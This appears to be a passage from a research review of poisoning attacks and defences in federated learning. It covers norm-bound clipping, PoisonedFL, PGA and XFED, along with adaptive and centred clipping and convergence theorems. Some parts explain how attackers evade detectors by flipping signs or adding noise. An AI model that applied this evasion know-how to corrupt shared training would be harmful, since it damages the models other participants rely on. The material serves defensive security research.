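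At 5%, there are 60 fake clients, and about six of them are among the 126 clients in an average round. Because the server clips each update to the typical honest norm, the fake clients together contribute 0.048 honest norms to the average. A single attacker contributed close to that amount in the photo experiments that Lycklama and colleagues ran at their chosen bound. The next table compares the two studies. Its last column gives the total if all pushes point the same way and honest clients undo none of them. This total is an upper limit, but a rough one because norms change during training.

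| Photo task | Hostile contribution per round, in typical honest norms | Rounds | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lycklama and colleagues, $r$ = 1.5 | 0.038 | 500 | 19 |
| Lycklama and colleagues, just below $r$ = 15 | 0.375 | 500 | 188 |
| Xie and colleagues, 5% fake clients | 0.048 | 10,000 | 476 |
| Xie and colleagues, 20% fake clients | 0.167 | 10,000 | 1,667 |

PGA did negligible damage with a contribution of up to 0.375 per round, while PoisonedFL ruined a model with about an eighth of that. The attacker's share therefore cannot explain the difference between the studies. PoisonedFL ran for 20 times as many rounds and pushed the model in the same direction in every round.

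Other settings made little difference. PoisonedFL worked with both evenly and unevenly distributed data across honest clients, whereas the older attacks did worse with even data. It also worked when clients trained for one to ten passes per round. On the clothing data, Xie and colleagues varied the fraction of clients in each round from 1% to 100%, with almost no effect. This is expected if the attack works by accumulation, since the hostile share of the average stays the same.

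### Do the earlier findings still hold?

Lycklama and colleagues showed that PGA does little harm in 500 rounds below certain bounds. That result still holds, but it does not show that those bounds stop untargeted attacks in general, and PoisonedFL is strong evidence that they don't. A server that trains for thousands of rounds with about 5% hostile clients cannot rely on a norm bound alone.

Xie and colleagues did not include PGA among the seven attacks they compared with PoisonedFL, so nobody has shown that PoisonedFL is stronger under equal conditions. PGA might be fairly consistent from round to round, because the model from which it starts gradient ascent changes only a little. Measuring its flipping rate would be an easy first test. Running PoisonedFL for 500 rounds in the set-up of Lycklama and colleagues, and PGA for 10,000 rounds, would show how much of the difference comes from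 the attack rather than the length of training.

The models differ too. Xie and colleagues used a small photo classifier that got 35% of images wrong without any attack, whereas Lycklama and colleagues started from one with a 20% error rate. A less accurate model may be easier to ruin, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the digit model was 97.7% accurate before PoisonedFL reduced it to guessing.

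Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion about very small shares is harder to challenge. If ρ is 0.1% and each hostile update is as long as a typical honest one, the attackers contribute 0.001 honest norms per round, or at most 10 over 10,000 rounds. That is less than PGA could have accumulated at $r$ = 1.5. Still, the loss of almost 5 points in their 5,000-round test at this share suggests that slow damage is possible, perhaps because their bound was looser. At 1%, the possible total is about 100 honest norms, still below the 188 in the table at which PGA did negligible damage. But PGA's pushes may have partly cancelled out, so a consistent attack might still do harm at this share.

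Whether an attacker could realistically control 5% of clients depends on how easily it can enrol fake ones. Xie and colleagues concede that their attack is hard to carry out in cross-silo training, where participants such as banks or hospitals verify one another beforehand.

### Looking for clients that never change direction

A client that pushes the same way in every round should stand out, because the signs in an honest client's updates change constantly. Xie and colleagues tried to use this difference to detect their own attack. The server counts how many signs each client flips between consecutive updates, averages the count over recent rounds and sorts the clients into two groups. It then removes the group with fewer flips and retrains the model.

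This worked well against the original attack, whose flip count is zero. But the attacker can randomly reverse some of the signs and make those entries tiny, so that they count as flips but hardly affect the sum. Once the attacker reversed more than about 8% of the signs, the detector found none of the fake clients, and the attack still reduced the photo model to guessing. If all entries start out equal in size and the attacker rescales the update to the bound, shrinking 8% of them to almost nothing weakens the push by only about 4%, because $\sqrt{0.92}$ is about 0.96.

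A second detector looked for clients that send nearly identical updates. The attacker can defeat it by adding different random noise to each update, but the noise must be about 1.2 times as long as the update itself. Under a norm bound, this noise uses up part of the permitted length, so the useful part of each update shrinks to about 64% of its former length. The noise mostly cancels in the average.

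Both detectors require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The first also needs a history for each client, but in a system with millions of phones, the server may rarely select the same phone twice.

Because the attack accumulates over many rounds, another defense is to limit how far the model moves in total. Xie and colleagues did this by rescaling the model's movement since the start of training to a preset length. On shopping records, when the server combined updates by taking the median for each weight, this lowered the error but left it high. The attacker had already determined most of the direction of movement, and rescaling shrinks useful learning along with the drift the attacker caused.

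### Attacks from 2026

Tests of more recent attacks do not show how well a plain norm bound works. The closest test is in *XFED*, which evaluates a defence called Clipped-Clustering, where the server clips each update to a fixed norm, divides the updates into two clusters and averages only the larger one. With 20% hostile clients, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 points under this defence, while the strongest version of the XFED attack lowered it by 20 to 80 points.

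Clustering probably explains PoisonedFL's poor result. The fake clients all send the same unusual vector, so they tend to form their own cluster, which the server discards. Combining clipping with a filter may therefore be a reasonable defence against PoisonedFL, but the combination failed against XFED.

Training time may also matter. In *XFED*, the digit model trained for only 275 rounds, and PoisonedFL lowered its accuracy by 14 points under a trimmed mean. Xie and colleagues used the same proportion of fake clients and the same kind of defence but trained for 6,000 rounds, and accuracy fell by 87 points. The networks, learning rates and division of the data also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. *XFED* attributes PoisonedFL's weaker results to the attack's sensitivity to parameter settings and says that the attack does not carry over well to cross-silo training.

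In the XFED attack, compromised clients do not communicate. Each one trains honestly, then shifts its result in the opposite direction by an amount it estimates from past global models. In the formulas in *XFED*, each client reverses its full set of new weights, not just the change since the start of the round. If the experiments followed those formulas, every compromised client pulls all the weights toward zero in every round. The attack would then resemble MPAF with an all-zero base model, and the clients' updates would align without communication because they all start from the same global model.

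*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that relies on drift. Hostile clients pick an update just inside the region a defence accepts and reverse some of its signs. Each update looks acceptable, but over many rounds the updates shift the centre of that region. The study includes 13 aggregation rules, but not averaging with a plain norm bound.

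## What can be proved about clipping

Researchers have proved several theorems about training with clipping that hold for every update the norm bound allows, whereas experiments test only particular attacks. Most of these theorems apply only when the server combines the clipped updates by a more complex rule than averaging, and none bounds the loss of accuracy.

### From a bounded error to a bounded gradient

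Convergence proofs usually assume that the loss $L$ is smooth, which means that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most a constant $\beta$ times that distance. It follows that

$$L(w')\le L(w)+\nabla L(w)\cdot(w'-w)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert w'-w\rVert_2^2 .$$

Suppose that all clients take part in every round and that each honest client sends the negative gradient of its own loss, as if it trained for a single step. Let $L$ be the honest clients' average loss. Without an attacker, the server's average would be $-\nabla L(w_t)$, and $e_t$ is the difference between the actual average and this one. If the server's learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, the inequality gives

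$$L(w_{t+1})\le L(w_t)-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert_2^2+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert e_t\rVert_2^2 .$$

A round therefore lowers the loss whenever the error is shorter than the gradient. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, add this inequality up over $T$ rounds and obtain

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert_2^2\le\frac{2\,(L(w_1)-L_{\min})}{\eta T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert e_t\rVert_2^2 .$$

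The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on, but the second does not. Training is therefore guaranteed to reach a region where the gradient's norm is about as large as the error the attacker can cause, but not to get any closer to a solution.

For plain averaging of clipped updates, the error is at most $2\alpha B$ if the bound is loose enough to leave honest updates unchanged. With one attacker among 30 clients and $B = 1$, the typical gradient therefore ends up no longer than about 0.067. A slightly sharper calculation shows that the attacker cannot raise the loss in any round where the gradient is longer than $\alpha B/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.034 here. This is the same as the earlier condition for reversing a round's progress.

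This guarantee holds against every attack and applies to the rule used in the experiments, but it does not cover how clients train in those experiments. The clients take many steps on small batches, the server often selects them at random, and a tight bound shortens honest updates. Each of these adds an error that the calculation does not account for.

### Why a small gradient does not ensure a good model

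With a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12 cw^2$, the gradient is $cw$. If $c = 1$, a gradient of 0.034 means the weight is 0.034 from its best value and the loss is 0.0006. If $c = 0.001$, the same gradient means the weight is 34 away and the loss is 0.6. An attack that keeps pushing the model in one direction can therefore ruin it without violating the guarantee.

A small change in the weights can also cause many errors. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the input. A change $d$ in the weights shifts this score by $d\cdot x$, which can be as large as the length of $d$ times the length of $x$. If those lengths are 0.067 and 10, the score can shift by 0.67, which is enough to flip the answer on an image with a score of 0.5 but changes no answers if every score is above 1. Accuracy jumps whenever a score crosses zero, even when smoothness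 limits how fast the loss changes.

### Robustness relative to the honest updates

The $2\alpha B$ limit is the same however closely the honest clients agree. Allouah and colleagues use a stricter standard, (f, κ)-robustness, under which the permitted error depends on how much the honest clients disagree. Suppose the server receives $n$ vectors, of which at most $f$ are hostile, and combines them by a rule $F$. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n-f$ vectors with mean $\bar x_S$,

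$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert_2^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert_2^2 .$$

The right-hand side is κ times the spread of the group, where spread is the average squared distance of the group's members from their mean. The inequality has to hold for every group because any of them could be the honest clients. If all honest updates are identical, their spread is zero and $F$ must return exactly that update.

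The trimmed mean and the median of each weight have this property, but plain averaging does not, with or without clipping. If 29 honest clients send (1, 0) and the attacker sends (−1, 0), clipping to a norm of 1 leaves every update unchanged, and the average is (0.93, 0) instead of (1, 0).

No rule can have a κ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/28 for one attacker among 30 clients. If the honest spread never exceeds $G^2$, the squared error is at most $\kappa G^2$, and the convergence inequality gives the same floor for the average squared gradient. Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that when clients have different data, no method can guarantee an average squared gradient below $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$, which corresponds to a gradient norm of about $0.09\,G$ for one attacker among 30.

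### Why a fixed threshold breaks this property

Allouah and colleagues prove that clipping updates to a fixed threshold and then applying a robust rule is not (f, κ)-robust for any κ. Their proof uses identical honest updates with norm twice the threshold.

Suppose 29 honest clients all send (2, 0) and the server clips each update to norm $B = 1$. The server then has 29 copies of (1, 0), and any robust rule returns (1, 0). Since the honest clients agree completely, the right answer is (2, 0), so the rule's error is 1. The hostile update does not contribute to this error, and plain averaging of the clipped updates has an error of at least 1.

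In this example, clipping halves the step but keeps its direction, so a server could compensate by doubling its learning rate. Clipping does more harm when honest updates differ in length. Suppose the model has one weight and there are ten honest clients, nine of which send −1 and one of which sends 9. The average is zero, so the model should not move. Clipping with a bound of 1 shrinks the 9 to 1, and the average becomes −0.8. The server then moves the model away from the honest clients' solution even without an attack, and a different learning rate would not prevent this.

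The lemma does not contradict the $2\alpha B$ limit, which, unlike (f, κ)-robustness, does not count the error from clipping honest updates.

Fixed thresholds were also unreliable in the experiments, where the server applied a trimmed mean after clipping. On MNIST digits with very uneven data, a threshold of 2 protected the model against sign flipping, but training failed completely under label flipping. With less uneven data and three hostile workers out of 15, 2 was the best of the four thresholds tested, but with four hostile workers accuracy fell below 50%. The researchers attribute this to attacks making honest gradients longer when workers' data differ, so that a threshold that was high enough at first later shortens them.

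### Adaptive Robust Clipping

The remedy that Allouah and colleagues propose is Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which chooses a new threshold in every round. The server sorts the updates by norm and computes

$$k=\left\lfloor 2\,\frac{f}{n}\,(n-f)\right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. It then clips the $k$ longest updates to the norm of the next longest and passes all $n$ updates to a robust rule.

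With $n$ = 30 and $f$ = 1, the formula gives 1.93, so the server clips only the longest update, to the length of the second longest. If the attacker sent the longest update, it shrinks to the length of the longest honest one. With three attackers the server clips five updates, and for any $f$ it clips at most half of all updates. ARC's threshold starts near the longest honest norm and moves towards the median as $f$ grows. By contrast, a server that sets its bound at the median norm times a multiplier above 1 can leave hostile updates longer than any honest one.

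If there is at least one attacker, $k$ is at least $f$, so the $k+1$ longest updates include at least one honest update. After clipping, no hostile update is longer than the longest honest one. ARC also handles the example in which a fixed threshold fails. If 29 clients send (2, 0), ARC's threshold is 2, so it leaves their updates unchanged.

If the rule $F$ is (f, κ)-robust, then ARC followed by $F$ is robust with a coefficient of

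$$\kappa+\frac{2f}{n-2f},$$

which is at most $3\kappa$. For one attacker among 30 clients, this adds 0.07. The theorem thus permits a larger error with ARC than without it, and shows only that ARC does not destroy the guarantee. It does not apply to plain averaging, which is not robust in this sense to begin with. If 29 clients send (2, 0) and the attacker sends (−2, 0), ARC followed by averaging gives (1.87, 0). However, the limit on hostile norms holds whatever rule comes next, so a server that averages after ARC would at least have a bound that follows the honest updates.

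ARC did far better in practice than its theorem suggests. Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks, recorded the best accuracy reached under each, and reported the lowest. The table shows this figure for CIFAR-10 photos with 16 honest workers and one hostile worker, where ARC clips one update per step. Without an attack, accuracy was 76.5% with uneven data and 70% with very uneven data. All four rules first replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, which reduces the differences between clients.

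| Rule after clipping | Uneven data, no clipping | Uneven data, ARC | Very uneven data, no clipping | Very uneven data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Median of each weight | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

In the tests on digit images, each of ten honest workers held images of roughly one digit. Without ARC, a single attacker kept accuracy at about 15% with either the trimmed mean or the geometric median. With ARC, both stayed above 85% against one or two attackers, and the trimmed mean still reached about 70% against three. ARC made little difference when the data were spread fairly evenly and there were few attackers. The tests did not include PGA, nor did they combine ARC with plain averaging. They also recorded only the best accuracy of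 each run, so they would not show a late collapse.

Allouah and colleagues also prove that ARC can go below the floor for all methods if the honest gradients are small when training starts. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which allows arbitrarily bad starting points, but the new theorem applies very narrowly. Without the assumption about the start, no method can tolerate a third of the clients being hostile when the honest spread can grow as fast as the squared average gradient. In this case, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the hostile share is below that third by less than one part in 2,560. That is impossible with fewer than 2,560 clients, so the theorem cannot explain the gains with 11 or 17 workers in this case.

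A second experiment supports the idea behind the theorem more directly. As the researchers increased the starting weights to as much as five times their normal size, ARC's advantage shrank and then disappeared. At five times the normal size, training failed even without an attacker.

### Clipping around a moving centre

A norm bound limits how far each update lies from zero. Centred clipping instead limits its distance from a reference point $v$, the server's current estimate of the honest average. The server improves the estimate in several passes over the same updates:

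$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the clipping radius. If the server starts at $v$ = 0 and makes only one pass, this is plain averaging of clipped updates with $B=\tau$. The norm-bounded rule in the experiments is thus the first step of centred clipping.

Further passes can reduce the error left by the first. Suppose 29 clients send (2, 0), the attacker sends a huge vector in the opposite direction, and $\tau$ = 1. Starting from 0, the first entry of the estimate moves to 0.93, 1.87 and 1.96 over three passes, and eventually settles at 1.966. With a fixed radius, an error of 1/29 remains because the attacker's clipped difference from the estimate always has length 1, while the honest clients' differences shrink as the estimate approaches 2.

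*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that centred clipping is equivalent to Huber aggregation, which picks the point $v$ with the lowest total Huber loss over all updates $x_i$. The Huber loss grows quadratically with the distance between $x_i$ and $v$ up to $\tau$, and linearly beyond it. At the chosen point, the clipped differences $x_i-v$ sum to zero, so centred clipping also stops moving there.

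Both rules are also provably (f, κ)-robust for any hostile minority, provided the server adjusts $\tau$ in each pass according to the honest mean and spread. The proof does not cover norm-bounded averaging, which makes one pass with a radius that depends on neither. A real server does not know either quantity, so it has to estimate them from updates that include hostile ones.

Even with the right radius, the result is biased when client data differ. Suppose half the honest updates lie at distance $G$ on one side of their mean and half at the same distance on the other, and 10% of all clients are hostile. The prescribed radius is $3G$, so the server clips no honest update. If the estimate starts exactly at the honest mean, hostile clients that all push in the same direction still move it by $0.3\,G$ in the first pass. When honest updates are more spread out, the server has to use a larger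 radius, which lets attackers move the estimate further.

For small enough hostile shares, Wang and colleagues derive the exact size of the bias. If all attackers push in the same direction, their formula reduces to

$$\lVert v-\bar x\rVert_2^2=\frac{f}{n-2f}\times(\text{honest spread}).$$

This factor is the smallest κ that any rule can have, so despite its bias, centred clipping does as well in the worst case as the best possible rule.

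The proposed alternative is a truncated quadratic loss, which stops growing once an update is farther than $\tau$ from the current estimate, so the server ignores that update instead of shortening it. Very distant updates then cause no bias, but an attacker who knows $\tau$ can place an update just inside the radius. The robustness coefficient proved for the truncated rule is the same as for centred clipping.

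The experiments are consistent with this. With five hostile clients among 20 on digit classification, the lowest accuracy under six attacks was 95.0% for the truncated rule and 9.8% for the Huber rule, which failed against large hostile updates. Against *A Little Is Enough*, which keeps hostile updates close to honest ones, the Huber rule did slightly better, with 94.3% accuracy to the truncated rule's 91.5% when seven clients were hostile.

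One result does not fit the expectation that the Huber rule's bias should grow with the number of attackers. On photos, when attackers sent enlarged multiples of the honest average, the rule's accuracy rose from 11% to 42% as their number went from two to four. Each attacker also enlarged its update less when there were more attackers, so the test does not isolate the effect of their share of the clients.

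### Rounds with a hostile majority

Robust rules need an honest majority among the clients selected in each round. If attackers are the majority, no rule that uses only that round's updates can reliably tell which are honest, as *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often this happens. If a single round exceeds the tolerated share with probability $P$ and rounds are independent, the probability of at least one such round in $W$ is

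$$1-(1-P)^W ,$$

which approaches 1 as training goes on. Suppose 5 of 20 clients are hostile and the server selects four per round. Attackers are then the majority in 3.2% of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 96%.

The limit matters little for large rounds, however. If the server selects 50 clients from a large population with ρ = 10%, attackers make up at least half of a round about once in a trillion rounds. A more realistic concern is that attackers may be online more often than honest clients. If attackers are 10% of the population and always available, while honest clients are available only a tenth of the time, attackers make up 53% of the available clients by the formula of Maric and Abbas.

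Plain averaging of clipped updates has no such breaking point, because the average has norm at most $B$ even if every selected client is hostile. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) extends this advantage to robust aggregation rules by clipping changes in the gradient.

In their method, the server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, each selected client sends the difference between its gradients at the current and previous models. The server clips these differences to $2\beta$ times the distance the model has just moved, combines them by a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate. Smoothness limits an honest client's difference to $\beta$ times that distance, so clipping doesn't affect honest clients unless they also compress what they send. A hostile majority can corrupt the estimate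 only in proportion to the model's last step, so its influence shrinks as the model converges, which would not happen with a fixed norm bound.

In each round, with a small probability $p$, a larger group of clients sends full gradients to refresh the estimate. In the example with 5 attackers among 20 clients, this group must have more than ten members so that attackers always make up less than half of it.

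Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls to a floor that depends on how much the clients' data differ. If all honest clients have the same data and the loss has no flat regions away from its minimum (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition), the method converges to the exact solution. The theorem requires a small learning rate, which in the same example with $p$ = 0.2 is only about a hundredth of the usual maximum of $1/\beta$. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* also objects that full gradients or large batches are inefficient for deep learning.

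To test the method, Malinovsky and colleagues invented the shift-back attack. Hostile clients behave honestly until they are the majority in a round, then send the vector from the current model back to the starting one. On a simple classification task with 5 attackers among 20 clients, the model stayed at its starting point without clipping and converged with clipping. On digit classification with a neural network, no robust rule in their tests withstood the attack without clipping. For the neural network, they replaced the method's gradient estimates with momentum, a running average of past gradients, and the theorem does not cover that version.

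The theorem also does not cover plain averaging. The server does not clip the full gradients, so if it averaged them, one attacker in the larger group could set the estimate to any value. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), other provably robust methods still need all or nearly all clients to take part, or rely on extra assumptions.

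### Proofs under weaker assumptions

Many older proofs assume that gradients never exceed some fixed length, which is false even for a quadratic loss. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence without this assumption for a method that combines clipping, momentum and a robust aggregation rule. The proof requires only a smooth loss, random gradient errors that are rarely very large, and a limit on how much clients' gradients differ at the start.

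But in this method, honest clients clip their messages for privacy, before adding random noise, and hostile clients can send vectors of any length. Without privacy noise, Islamov and colleagues switch clipping off and prove convergence from the robust rule and momentum alone. Their theorem therefore doesn't show whether a norm bound works as a defence, and it doesn't apply to plain averaging.

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, relax the smoothness assumption itself. They let the gradient change faster where it is already large, as it does for steep losses such as $w^4$. An ordinary step can then overshoot badly, so the server rescales the combined update to a fixed length in every round. After $K$ rounds, the smallest expected gradient so far is at most

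$$O\left(K^{-1/4}\right)+4\kappa\zeta ,$$

where $\zeta$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ and κ is a robustness coefficient defined with distances instead of squared distances. To halve the first term, the server needs 16 times as many rounds. The second term never shrinks, and it disappears only if all honest clients have the same gradients.

This method limits the length of the combined update rather than each client's update, so it too depends on a robust rule. With plain averaging, a single attacker could still choose the direction of every step. In the two-weight example without a norm bound, rescaling the poisoned average to length 1 gives (−0.71, −0.71), which points the wrong way.
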